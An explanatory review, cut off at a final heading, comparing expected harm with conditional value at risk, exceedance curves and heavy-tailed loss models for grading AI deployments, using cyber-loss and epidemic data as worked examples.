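# Risk-averse alternatives to expected harm: conditional value at risk, exceedance curves and societal-risk limits in grading AI systems

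## Expected harm, loss distributions and heavy tails

Expected harm is the average loss an activity causes over a stated period, with each possible loss weighted by its probability. Engineers use it for dams, reactors and flood defences, and assessors have started to grade AI systems the same way. The score does not depend on whether deaths are clustered in a single event, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred deaths counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of one death.

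Other fields have tools that can treat large losses differently from expected harm. Banks and insurers use conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes. Insurers and reactor engineers use loss exceedance curves, which plot the chance of exceeding each size of loss. Regulators of chemical plants and similar hazards set a limit, called the F-N criterion line, on such a curve for deaths. British safety law can require an operator to buy a safeguard that costs several times what it is worth, and the multiple is called the disproportion factor. Whether any of these grades an AI system better than expected harm depends on the shape of the system's loss distribution and on what the grade is for.

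### How to compute expected harm

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list what an assessor has to specify before the number is meaningful: the type of harm and its unit, the period, the territory, and what counts as causing the harm. They suggest a period of twelve months, but note that this would exclude a bioweapon project that takes several years. The territory probably has to be the whole world. For causation, they start from harm that would not have happened without the model, perhaps narrowed to direct effects, which would include a criminal's victim but not a worker who loses a job to automation. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, they would usually count only the increase, and measure it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks adds far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

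The grade applies to a deployment, meaning a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for evaluating deployed AI, starts from this premise. A model with a tool that moves money has different losses from the same model without one.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the standard form for listing what could go wrong, as a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. Expected harm, written E[L], where L is the loss, is the sum of each scenario's probability times its consequence. For AI misuse, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split each scenario further into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues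 (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply much the same factors to derive limits for cyber misuse.

In an invented example, criminals with access to a chatbot attempt 1,000 payment frauds a year, succeed in 2% of them and take $50,000 each time. The expected harm from fraud is 1,000 × 0.02 × $50,000, or $1 million a year. They also make five attacks a year on hospital networks, each with a 1% chance of success and $40 million of damage if it succeeds, which adds $2 million. Total expected harm is $3 million a year. If the same people would have caused $2.2 million of expected harm a year without the chatbot, the increase due to the chatbot is $800,000.

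Expected harms can be added even if the frauds and the hospital attacks rise and fall together, as Srivastava notes, as long as no loss is counted twice. Dependence does affect the rest of the distribution of total harm, which is a large part of why expected harm is easier to compute than the alternatives.

No list of scenarios is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick added an "other" category with its own probability. Leaving it out amounts to giving every unlisted disaster a probability of zero.

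### Three systems with the same expected harm

The loss distribution describes which losses can occur and how probable each is. It can conveniently be written as the chance that the loss exceeds x, for every x. For deaths, the chance of N deaths or more is often easier to read.

Take three invented AI systems, A, B and C, each with at most one accident a year.

| System | Deaths in an accident | Chance of 1 or more deaths in a year | Chance of 100 or more | Chance of 100,000 or more | Expected harm (deaths a year) |
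|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 100,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.1 |

Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as "probability times consequence" because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss, which they considered plainly different. A single number, they wrote, is "not a big enough concept". TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an engineering textbook, makes a milder version of the same complaint, that the expected value does not show whether many small losses or a few large ones drive it. Both are right that expected value describes risk incompletely, but it does not follow that two systems with the same expected harm should get different grades. An assessor could study the full distribution of losses and still decide that only expected harm matters.

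That is the position of a risk-neutral assessor, who gives A, B and C the same grade, and there is a fair amount to say for it. Suppose each system puts the same ten million people at equal risk. Each person's chance of dying from it in a given year is then one in 100 million, whether the system is A, B or C. Nobody among the ten million has a reason of personal safety to prefer one to another. And across enough independent systems, the toll comes out near 0.1 deaths per system per year for all three types. (For C, "enough" means many millions of systems, and copies of one AI model, which may share a flaw, are poor candidates for independence.)

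A risk-averse assessor answers differently. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024), a review of very heavy-tailed losses, gives the usual definition, in which the assessor scores a loss by a convex function v, so that each further death adds at least as much badness as the one before. With v(0) = 0, a system that kills n people with probability 0.1/n scores 0.1 × v(n)/n. If v curves upward, v(n)/n grows with n, so every such assessor ranks A first, B second and C last.

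Risk aversion alone fixes the order of the three systems, but the distances between their scores depend on how fast badness grows with deaths. If it grows as deaths to the power 1.2, the scores are 0.1 for A, 0.25 for B and 1 for C. If it grows as the square, they are 0.1, 10 and 10,000. An assessor who wanted to minimise the chance that anybody dies would reverse the order, since C kills no one in all but one year in a million.

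People seem to give rare disasters extra weight. Merz, Elmer and Thieken (2009), in *Significance of "high probability/low damage" versus "low probability/high damage" flood events*, concluded that rare, very damaging floods matter more to society than the expected annual damage suggests, and that allowing for risk aversion can change which flood defences a community should build. Rheinberger (2010), in *Comment on "Significance of 'high probability/low damage' versus 'low probability/high damage' flood events"*, replied that Merz, Elmer and Thieken's indicator of risk aversion may lead to inefficient choices of defence. Public concern is evidence about what people care about, but using it to give rare disasters extra weight requires a further argument.

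Even a risk-neutral assessor should notice that the failure probabilities of the three systems are not equally easy to check. Srivastava gives the formula for a record with no failures. At 95% confidence, 29 independent trials without a failure put the failure rate below 0.1, and 2,995 put it below 0.001. If a trial is one system running for one year, a few decades of records can test the figure for A. By the same formula, B needs about three thousand system-years without a failure, and C needs about three million. C's grade therefore depends on a model of how the accident might happen. If the model is wrong and the true probability is one in 100,000, C's expected harm is 1 death a year.

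### Heavy tails and the tail index

Real systems rarely have just one size of accident. Suppose a system can have accidents with 1 death, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the yearly probability of each size is 0.1 divided by the number of deaths. A, B and C are three cases in this series. Each size adds 0.1 deaths a year to expected harm, so expected harm is infinite if the sizes have no upper limit. If the largest accident causes a billion deaths, there are ten sizes and expected harm is 1 death a year. Seven tenths of that comes from accidents with 1,000 deaths or more, which together happen about once in 9,000 years.

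The sum resembles the St. Petersburg paradox, which Chen and Wang retell. A lottery pays 2ⁿ dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ, for every whole number n from 1 up. Each term adds one dollar to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite. A risk-neutral player should pay any price for a ticket, but few people would pay more than 20 dollars.

The ladder is a rough version of a power law. In the simplest power law, the Pareto distribution with a minimum loss of 1, the chance of exceeding x is

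P(L > x) = 1/xᵃ

and the exponent a is the tail index. A smaller a means a heavier tail. With a = 2, exceeding a threshold ten times as high is a hundred times less likely. With a = 1, as on the ladder, it is ten times less likely, and with a = 0.5 only about three times. Compare an exponential distribution with an average loss of 1. The chance of exceeding 10 is about one in 22,000, and the chance of exceeding 20 is about one in 485 million.

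A loss distribution is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) gives a test based on the hazard rate, which measures how likely a loss that has reached x is to stop there. The distribution is heavy-tailed if this rate falls to zero as x grows. For a Pareto distribution with shape parameter a, the rate is a/x, so a loss that has reached 1,000 is roughly a thousand times less likely to stop within the next unit than one that has reached 1.

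The tail index also decides whether an average exists. For a loss that cannot be negative, the mean equals the area under the graph of P(L > x). With a minimum loss of 1, the stretch from 0 to 1 contributes an area of 1, and the rest is the area under 1/xᵃ from 1 to infinity:

E[L] = 1 + 1/(a − 1) = a/(a − 1), for a greater than 1.

At a = 2 the mean is 2, and at a = 1.1 it is 11. When a is 1 or less, the area has no limit, so the mean is infinite. The variance depends on the average of L², which by a similar calculation is a/(a − 2) when a is above 2. When a is 2 or less, the variance is infinite.

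The mean becomes hard to estimate well before a falls to 1. With a = 1.1, half of all accidents cause a loss below 1.9, but the mean loss is 11. About 4 of those 11 units come from the part of losses above 10,000, and only one accident in 25,000 exceeds that level. An assessor with records of a few thousand accidents would most likely have seen none that large and would underestimate the mean. The usual error bars would not reveal the problem, because they assume a finite variance.

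When the tail index a is 1 or below, the sample average grows without limit as data accumulate. Chen and Wang stress that Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a mean by averaging random draws, then stops working. The estimates they collect include tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, so the case is realistic. Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate AI risk. Their method fits distributions with an upper bound to quantities such as damage, so it gives a finite figure however heavy the true tail is. They acknowledge that it probably underestimates the total risk when tails are fat, and they recommend modelling tail risk separately.

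### What a cap on losses does

One objection to an infinite expected loss is that real losses are bounded. A war cannot kill more people than are alive, and a firm cannot lose more than it is worth. Any loss with an upper bound has a finite mean, even if the data look like a power law with tail exponent a below 1. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) builds on this point.

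An assessor can cap the Pareto loss at M, counting any larger loss as M. The mean is then the area under the graph up to M, which is 2√M − 1 for a = 0.5. This gives a mean of 199 with a cap of 10,000 and 19,999 with a cap of 100 million. The median loss is 4 under either cap, and 99 accidents in 100 cause a loss of 10,000 or less. The hundredfold rise in the mean comes from what the assessor assumes about the remaining accident in each 100.

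It also matters how the assessor applies the cap. Taleb and Cirillo distinguish three ways, and for a = 0.5 they give these means:

| Treatment of the tail | Mean with a cap of 10,000 | Mean with a cap of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Count losses above the cap as the cap | 199 | 19,999 |
| Bend the tail smoothly toward the cap (Taleb and Cirillo's own method) | about 176 | about 17,700 |
| Drop losses above the cap and scale up the other probabilities | 100 | 10,000 |

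Chen and Wang accept that caps make the mean finite but warn that the corrected figures can vary or even mislead. The two papers essentially agree on the arithmetic. How useful the finite mean is to an assessor depends on how firm the cap is. A reinsurance contract sets a maximum claim, but the only firm cap on deaths from an AI system is the world's population. A cap of eight billion gives a mean of about 179,000 deaths per accident, with the median still at 4, so a grade based on that mean depends more on the population figure than on the system.

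Data will not settle whether losses are bounded or have an infinite mean. Taleb and Cirillo show that a bounded tail and an unbounded one look almost identical until losses come close to the bound. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) uses infinite-mean models but acknowledges that nobody can be sure one generated any real dataset.

### Ranking, limits and spending

How much damage this does depends on what the grade is used for. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, that AI risk assessment cannot yet support comparing risks across systems, enforcing thresholds, measuring how well mitigations work, or deciding where to direct evaluation and monitoring. For someone grading systems, these come down to three tasks: ranking the systems, setting a limit on their risk, and deciding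 what to spend on safeguards.

Expected harm ranks A, B and C equally, but any strictly risk-averse rule separates them. Expected harm cannot rank systems whose mean loss is infinite, since a system that has the same accidents half as often still has infinite expected harm. Chen and Wang point out that, whatever the means, a system is better if it has a lower chance of exceeding every size of loss. This test does not help rank A, B and C, because A has the highest chance of at least one death and the lowest chance of a hundred.

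Setting a limit requires choosing a threshold as well as ordering the systems, and the results can disagree with a ranking. All three systems would pass a limit of 0.2 expected deaths a year. If a regulator instead allowed accidents with 100 or more deaths at most once in 10,000 years, B would fail because its rate is once in 1,000 years. A and C would pass, even though every risk-averse ranking above puts C last. Koessler and colleagues observe that when regulators limit deaths, they specify several pairs of probability and severity more often than a single expected value.

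How much to spend on a safeguard depends on how much it reduces harm. A safeguard that halves the chance of an accident prevents 0.05 expected deaths a year on A, B or C. At an assumed $10 million per life, a risk-neutral assessor would pay up to $500,000 a year for it on any of them. The risk-averse assessor with the power of 1.2 would value it ten times as highly on C as on A. If expected harm is infinite, so is the benefit of halving it, and the risk-neutral assessor would pay any price. A cap on deaths makes the budget finite, but with a = 0.5, moving the assumed cap from 10,000 deaths to 100 million raises the budget for the same safeguard on the same system about a hundredfold.

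## How heavy the tails of AI losses may be

The tail index of 0.5 in the last example was an assumption. The record of AI incidents is too short and too mixed to estimate the index reliably, so an assessor has to use an estimate from harms that AI could make larger, mainly cyberattacks and epidemics, or derive one from a model of how systems fail.

### Recorded AI losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to insure AI systems, compares the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Its incident index averages four series: cases in the AI Incident Database (mostly from the press), lawsuits over generative AI, and the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic each publish on matters such as banned accounts and illegal content. Its usage index combines user numbers, messages, the volume of text processed and business spending.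 Incidents rose to 3.8 times their 2023 level and use rose to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

Leaving out any one series, the ratio falls by between 69% and 89%. Leaving out both the incident database and the lawsuits reverses the trend, although missing company data for 2023 partly explains that. In the one comparison within a single company, the ratio fell by only about 12%, as OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. The large drop therefore relies heavily on press reports and lawsuits, and Trout and colleagues suspect that the press misses a growing share of incidents. Businesses also have good reason to keep quiet about their own AI failures. The company figures have a different problem, because they include harms that the company prevented.

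The index counts incidents regardless of size, so it cannot show whether the largest are growing. Trout and colleagues rely on examples for evidence on this. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honour. In 2025 a solar company sued Google over false statements in its AI search results, which the company said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since brought wrongful-death suits that could each settle for millions.

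Trout and colleagues call these examples "signs of thickening tails", but the largest loss would probably have grown with the number of incidents even if the tail had not changed. If losses follow a power law with tail index a, the largest of n losses grows roughly as n to the power 1/a. With a tail index of 0.7, four times as many incidents would make the largest loss about seven times as large. The examples are better evidence that people now use AI where mistakes cause larger losses.

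### Cyber losses

Cyber incidents have a longer record than AI incidents. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States, and measured each by the number of identities exposed. If losses above a threshold u follow a power law, the standard estimate of the tail exponent a is 1 divided by the average of ln(x/u), where x is the size of each loss above u. With a threshold of about 70,000 identities, they estimated a at 0.7, give or take 0.1, which implies an infinite mean unless losses are capped.

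The estimate is fairly robust. It was the same before and after a surge in incidents that peaked in 2006, and the distribution was similar across companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. For thefts of more than 70,000 identities, a more flexible curve fitted no better than the power law. Below that threshold the power law did not fit, probably because the database lacks most small thefts.

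An organisation cannot lose more records than it holds, and Maillart and Sornette found that the largest losses grow with the number of employees raised to the power 1.3. The limit across all organisations is much less firm. The biggest breach in their data, at the retailer TJX, exposed more than 90 million identities, but a 2013 breach at Yahoo affected nearly 3 billion accounts. With a tail index of 0.7, about one in eleven breaches at least as large as TJX's would reach the size of Yahoo's, so a breach that large was not very surprising.

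An index for records need not be the index for money. Suppose the cost of a breach grows as the number of records to the power 0.6, because notifying a million customers costs less than a thousand times as much as notifying a thousand. Dividing 0.7 by 0.6 gives a tail index of about 1.2 for money, and the mean becomes finite. (The 0.6 is invented.)

Direct data on monetary losses are scarcer. In *Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk*, Eling and Wirfs (2015) picked 994 cyber incidents out of 22,075 operational losses in a commercial database. None of the five standard distributions they tried fitted adequately on its own. The best fit came from the peaks-over-threshold method, which uses an ordinary distribution for losses below a threshold and a generalised Pareto distribution above it. When the generalised Pareto's shape parameter ξ is positive, the tail index is 1/ξ. In *What are the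 actual costs of cyber risk events?*, Eling and Wirfs (2019) used the same method to separate "cyber risks of daily life" from extreme ones.

Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, studied three databases, the largest of which holds 111,253 incidents. In most cases they found a tail index below 1, which implies an infinite mean. But the estimate depends on where the analyst decides the tail begins. For accounts affected in malicious incidents, two rules for choosing that threshold gave 0.84 and 1.29, so only the first implies an infinite mean. For negligent incidents, the same rules gave 0.62 and 0.88. Only 5,789 incidents since 2001 in the largest database had a known financial loss.

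*Modelling maximum cyber incident losses of German organisations* criticises earlier work, including Eling and Wirfs's, for relying on public sources whose completeness and representativeness nobody can ensure. Eling and colleagues tested whether firms had hidden smaller incidents before US states began to require them to disclose data breaches. If so, many more small incidents should have appeared after the laws took effect. The researchers compared the six months before and after each law and found no clear change in the size of losses or of the firms affected. This is mildly reassuring, though the test covers only personal data in the United States.

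A single tail index for cyber risk may also combine types of attack whose tails differ in heaviness. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) fitted a heavy-tailed model to complaints filed with the French Gendarmerie and proposed classifying attacks by how heavy their tails are.

### Epidemic deaths

AI could enlarge epidemics by helping someone make or release a pathogen. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. They transformed the tolls so that the world's population no longer acted as a cap, then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution above 200,000 deaths. The shape parameter was 1.62, which implies a tail index of 0.62 and, without the population cap, an infinite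 mean.

Only about 25 epidemics lie above that threshold, and the standard error of the shape parameter is 0.52. A conventional 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6, which corresponds to a tail index between 0.4 and 1.7. Cirillo and Taleb repeated the fit after randomly varying every death toll by up to 20%, and the mean stayed infinite. This tests for errors in the chronicles, but it doesn't add any large epidemics to the sample.

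Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and questioned whether they follow a power law. He estimated an index of 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths, but the estimate rose as he raised the threshold. Under a true power law, it would stay stable. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, fitted the whole dataset well and reproduced the rising estimates in simulation. For the 21 epidemics above 350,000 deaths, he could not distinguish between the two distributions.

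The log-normal needs a cap nearly as much as the power law does, even though its mean is finite. With Corral's fitted parameters, that mean is about 25 million deaths, five times the average in the records, and more than half of it comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive.

Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, tried several forms of cap on epidemic death tolls, holding the tail index at 0.62 and the world population at eight billion. Depending on the cap, the average toll of epidemics above 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million. The average in the data is 14 million, but the record has too few huge epidemics to determine which form of cap is best.

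*COVID-19: Tail Risk and Predictive Regressions* (2020) cites an estimate close to 1 by Beare and Toda for COVID-19 infections across US counties early in the pandemic. That figure describes how unevenly one disease spread, so it should not count as a second estimate of how large epidemics get.

### Deriving a tail from a threshold

A theory of failure might imply a tail index even where there are no losses to count. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) takes this approach, using catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change state abruptly.

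Let x measure how far an AI system has departed from safe behaviour, and let k be a control parameter, such as the computing power behind the system or the intensity of attacks on it. Below a critical value of k, the system settles near x = 0. Above it, that safe state disappears and the system moves to one where it causes a loss that increases with x. Since k fluctuates at random, it may exceed the critical value by some distance d.

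The tail depends on how the loss varies with d. Suppose the loss just past the threshold is 1/dˢ for some positive s, which is enormous when d is small. The loss then exceeds y only if d is less than y^(−1/s). If k is about equally likely to land anywhere near the threshold, the chance of this is proportional to y^(−1/s), so the loss has a power-law tail with index 1/s. For example, suppose k is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2, the threshold is 1 and the loss is 1/d. The loss has a 5% chance of exceeding 10, because k must land between 1 and 1.1, and a 0.5% chance of exceeding 100. The tail index is 1, even though k is never more than 2.

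Now suppose the loss grows as dˢ. It exceeds y only if d is larger than y to the power 1/s, so a large loss requires a large excursion of k. The loss is bounded if k is bounded, and it has tail index b/s if k has a power-law tail with index b. Perrier's worked example, the fold, behaves this way because its resting point, the minimum of x³ − kx, is at x = √(k/3), which grows as the square root of d.

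Perrier's theorem conflates the two cases. It equates the chance of a very large loss with the chance of crossing the threshold, on the ground that the extra distance needed for such a loss shrinks to zero. That distance shrinks when the loss is 1/dˢ, but then very large losses occur only near the threshold and are much rarer than crossings. Later in the proof, the required distance grows with the loss, and in that case a power-law tail appears only if k already has one.

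For AI, it seems more natural to assume that harm grows with distance past the danger point, since the alternative implies that pushing a system further past that point makes it less harmful. Under that assumption, the heavy tail has to come from k, and Perrier does not specify what k would be in practice. The model gives a reason to watch for thresholds, but it does not provide a tail index that an assessor could use.

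### Adding a small chance of extreme failure

A simpler construction is the mixture model in Perrier (2025), *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*. The assessor takes a loss distribution from a comparable system without AI, such as an older warehouse robot, and assumes that with a small probability ε the AI version fails in an extreme way instead. The chance that the loss exceeds x is then

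P(L > x) = (1 − ε) × P(ordinary loss > x) + ε × P(extreme loss > x).

Perrier models ordinary losses with a gamma distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, and extreme losses with a generalised Pareto distribution. For large x the gamma term becomes negligible, so the mixture has the same tail index as the extreme losses, however small their weight ε is.

In an invented example, the ordinary loss from a single use of an AI system averages $1,000, but one use in 1,000 fails badly, with a Pareto-distributed loss of at least $1 million and a tail index of 1.5. The average bad failure then costs $3 million, and the expected loss per use is about $4,000, three quarters of it from bad failures. An assessor with 500 uses on record has a 61% chance of having seen no bad failures, in which case they would estimate the expected loss at about $1,000. Lowering the tail index to 1.1 raises the true expected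 loss to about $12,000.

Perrier suggests that experts first choose ε and the shape parameter, then revise them as data arrive. The shape parameter is harder to revise. If one use in 1,000 led to a bad failure, the assessor would need about 25,000 uses to collect 25 bad failures. Cirillo and Taleb had data on roughly that many epidemics, and their estimate still left the tail index anywhere between 0.4 and 1.7. The experts' choice of index would therefore largely determine the grade for years.

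### Why incident history may mislead

Missing incidents can distort a tail index if reporting depends on the size of the loss. Anterola and colleagues contrast the $16.6 billion of losses reported to the FBI in 2024 with an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, which has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The two figures cover different territories and costs, but under-reporting is clearly large. If victims reported one loss in ten regardless of size, only the estimated frequency of losses would be wrong, not the index. But if the chance that a loss enters the database rises in proportion to its size to the power 0.2, the recorded tail index is 0.2 too low and the tail looks heavier than it is. Firms that hide their worst failures make the tail look lighter.

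Eling and colleagues found long delays before cyber incidents reach the databases, so the latest years always appear to have had fewer incidents than they did. Those years matter most for AI because the systems change so quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that pace it grows 64-fold in two years, so the early entries in a two-year record describe systems that could do far less damage than the latest ones.

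The record also consists mainly of separate accidents at separate firms, while three providers supply more than 80% of business deployments, by Trout and colleagues' count. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model a population of AI agents built on a single shared model. A fault in the shared model affects all the agents at once, and adding more agents does not dilute the worst losses. Their parameters are only illustrative, but an insurer cannot estimate how large the losses from such a fault would be using a record that does not contain one.

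Losses from deliberate attacks are the hardest to estimate. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, accidents strike at random, whereas an attacker chooses the target, and an AI model that everyone relies on is an attractive one. Most attackers in the cyber databases had limited skill or wanted money, so they had little reason to cause the greatest possible damage. A group that wanted to cause such damage but lacked the expertise would not appear in those databases, yet this is the group that a capable AI system could help most. Similarly, an assessor can learn almost nothing from epidemic history about pathogens designed or released on purpose.

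### Which tail indices are defensible

How far a borrowed index applies depends on what AI changes. If AI produces more attacks of the same kind, losses become more frequent but the index stays the same. The index also stays the same if AI doubles the damage of every attack, although with a = 0.7 the chance of exceeding any high threshold rises by about 60%. The index falls only if AI enlarges the biggest attacks proportionally more than the small ones, for instance by removing an obstacle that used to stop attacks from spreading.

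| Harm | Defensible tail index | Mean before a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Records or accounts exposed in cyber incidents | 0.6 to 1.3 | Infinite over most of the range |
| Money lost in cyber incidents | 0.6 to 1.3, on thinner data | Probably infinite |
| Deaths in natural epidemics | 0.4 to 1.7, or a log-normal | Undecided |
| Deaths in deliberate epidemics | No estimate; the natural range is a starting point | Unknown |
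| Loss of control over an AI system | No estimate | Unknown |

These ranges are wide enough to change a grade. With an index of 0.6, about one in 16 cyber incidents above a high threshold is more than a hundred times that threshold, compared with one in 400 with an index of 1.3. For epidemics, the figures at the two ends of the range are one in six and one in 2,500. An assessor who reports a result for a single index should therefore also report it for both ends of the range.

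The value of the transaction or data usually limits the loss from everyday failures, such as a wrong refund or a corrupted file. A distribution without a heavy tail may describe these failures well enough, provided the assessor separately models the chance that the same error affects thousands of customers at once.

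## Conditional value at risk: how it is computed and what it ignores

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which bank regulators call expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, where α is a confidence level the assessor picks. If α is 95%, CVaR averages the worst 5% of outcomes. If α is 0, it averages all outcomes and so equals expected harm.

A simpler measure, value at risk (VaR), is the smallest loss x such that the chance of losing x or less is at least α. VaR can be far lower than CVaR, as in the earlier example of a chatbot with 1,000 attempted frauds and five attempted hospital attacks a year. If every attempt succeeds or fails independently, about 95.1% of years have no successful hospital attack, so the 95% VaR is the loss in a bad year for fraud, about $1.7 million. Nearly all of the worst 5% of years include a successful hospital attack, and the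 95% CVaR is about $41 million.

If each hospital attack has a 1.1% chance of success instead of 1%, a successful attack happens in 5.4% of years. VaR then jumps to more than $40 million, but CVaR rises only to about $42 million.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, object that VaR gives no information about how large the losses beyond it are, and that it can jump when the assessor raises the confidence level α slightly. They prove that CVaR changes continuously with α.

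### Losses that come in lumps

A list of scenarios has only a few possible losses, each with its own probability, and the boundary of the worst 5% often cuts through one of them. Take a system with a 4% chance of losing 100 and a 96% chance of losing nothing. Its 95% VaR is 0. The worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 4% with a loss of 100 and another 1% with no loss, so

CVaR = (0.04 × 100 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.05 = 80.

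To compute CVaR for any list of losses, the assessor sorts them from largest to smallest and adds up their probabilities until the total reaches 1 − α, counting only as much of the last loss's probability as is needed. The assessor then multiplies each loss by its counted probability, adds the products and divides by 1 − α. Rockafellar and Uryasev describe this partial counting as splitting an atom of probability.

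Two common shortcuts skip the split. One averages only the losses strictly above VaR, which gives 100 for this system. The other averages all losses at or above VaR, which gives 4, because VaR is 0 and every outcome counts. Both equal CVaR if the distribution is smooth. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), a machine-learning paper, starts from the "at or above" definition but then gives a more general formula that handles lumps correctly.

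Expected shortfall and CVaR have sometimes had slightly different definitions. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, showed that the two are identical once both handle lumps properly. They also showed that the average of the worst 5% of a growing sample settles on the true value, which a sample percentile may never do. If a system has exactly a 5% chance of losing 100, the usual estimate of its 95% VaR keeps switching between 0 and 100 however much data arrives. (Acerbi and Tasche write α for the share in the tail, so their 5% is 95% here.)

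### The minimisation formula and the worst average

The general formula is Rockafellar and Uryasev's. CVaR is the smallest value, over all choices of a number t, of

t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − α).

The reason is easier to see if we treat t as money set aside in advance and the second term as the expected overrun at a price of 1/(1 − α) per dollar, which is $20 at 95%. Setting aside one more dollar saves P(L > t)/(1 − α) dollars, so it is worth doing as long as the chance of an overrun is above 1 − α. The best t is therefore VaR. At that point the expression equals VaR plus the average amount by which the worst 1 − α of outcomes exceed it, which is CVaR. For the system with a 4% chance of losing 100, the expression is 80 at t = 0, 90 at t = 50 and 100 at t = 100.

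The formula is mostly useful for reducing CVaR, because it lets people search over safeguards and t together without computing VaR for each combination of safeguards. If the list of scenarios is finite and losses depend linearly on the decisions, the search is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly even when it is large. This was the main advance of Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper on CVaR, *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. Their 2002 paper extends the method to limits on CVaR at several confidence levels at once.

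CVaR is also the worst average loss over a range of possible probabilities, which suits an assessor who distrusts the original ones. Suppose an opponent may raise the probabilities of some outcomes and lower others, but may not multiply any of them by more than 1/(1 − α). CVaR is the highest average loss the opponent can produce. To reach it, the opponent applies the full multiple to the probability of the largest loss, then the next largest, and so on until the new probabilities add up to 1, which happens when the worst 1 − α share of the original outcomes has been covered. Acerbi and Tasche's proofs use the same weights in a slightly different form.

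At the 95% level, the opponent can multiply a probability by at most 20, and so can raise the chance of losing 100 from 4% to 80%. This gives an average loss of 80, as before. System C from the first section has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100,000 people. The opponent can raise that chance to one in 50,000, which gives an average of 2 deaths a year.

So the 95% CVaR protects against a probability that is up to 20 times too low, which may not be enough for C. It also doesn't help with a scenario that the assessor left out, since any multiple of zero is zero. And the opponent can raise every outcome's probability by up to the same factor, although C's accident rate is far harder to check than A's.

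### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. For losses, they are:

- Monotonicity: if one system's loss is never larger than another's, its score is no higher.
- Subadditivity: the score of two systems together is no higher than the sum of their separate scores.
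- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss of c adds c to the score.

VaR is not subadditive, which means the VaR of two systems together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. For example, if two independent systems each have a 4% chance of losing 100, each has a 95% VaR of 0. Together they lose nothing with probability 92.16%, lose 100 with probability 7.68% and lose 200 with probability 0.16%. Their joint 95% VaR is 100 because the chance of no loss is below 95%.

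CVaR behaves better. It is 80 for each system, and for the pair it is

(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2,

well below the sum of 160. The split is essential here. With the "at or above VaR" shortcut, the systems would score 4 each and about 102 together, which breaks subadditivity by a wide margin.

Because CVaR is subadditive, a regulator who assesses AI systems one at a time can add their CVaRs to get an upper limit on the CVaR of their total loss, even if the systems share a fault. Adding their VaRs doesn't guarantee an upper limit on the VaR of the total. If the two systems above always failed together, they would lose 200 with probability 4%, and their joint CVaR would be 160, exactly the sum of their separate CVaRs.

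As an argument for CVaR over expected harm, though, coherence is weak. Expected harm has all four properties too, and so does the largest possible loss. (Coherence also does not imply agreement with expected-utility theory, whose axioms CVaR violates.)

Not everyone will want all four properties. The risk-averse assessor whose badness score grows as deaths to the power 1.2 rejects positive homogeneity, because doubling every death toll multiplies that score by 2.3 instead of 2. Translation invariance makes most sense for a bank, which can hold a dollar of capital against each dollar of certain loss. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent of capital, and they propose a measure whose value is a set of acceptable safeguards instead of a single number.

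### Why bank regulators replaced VaR

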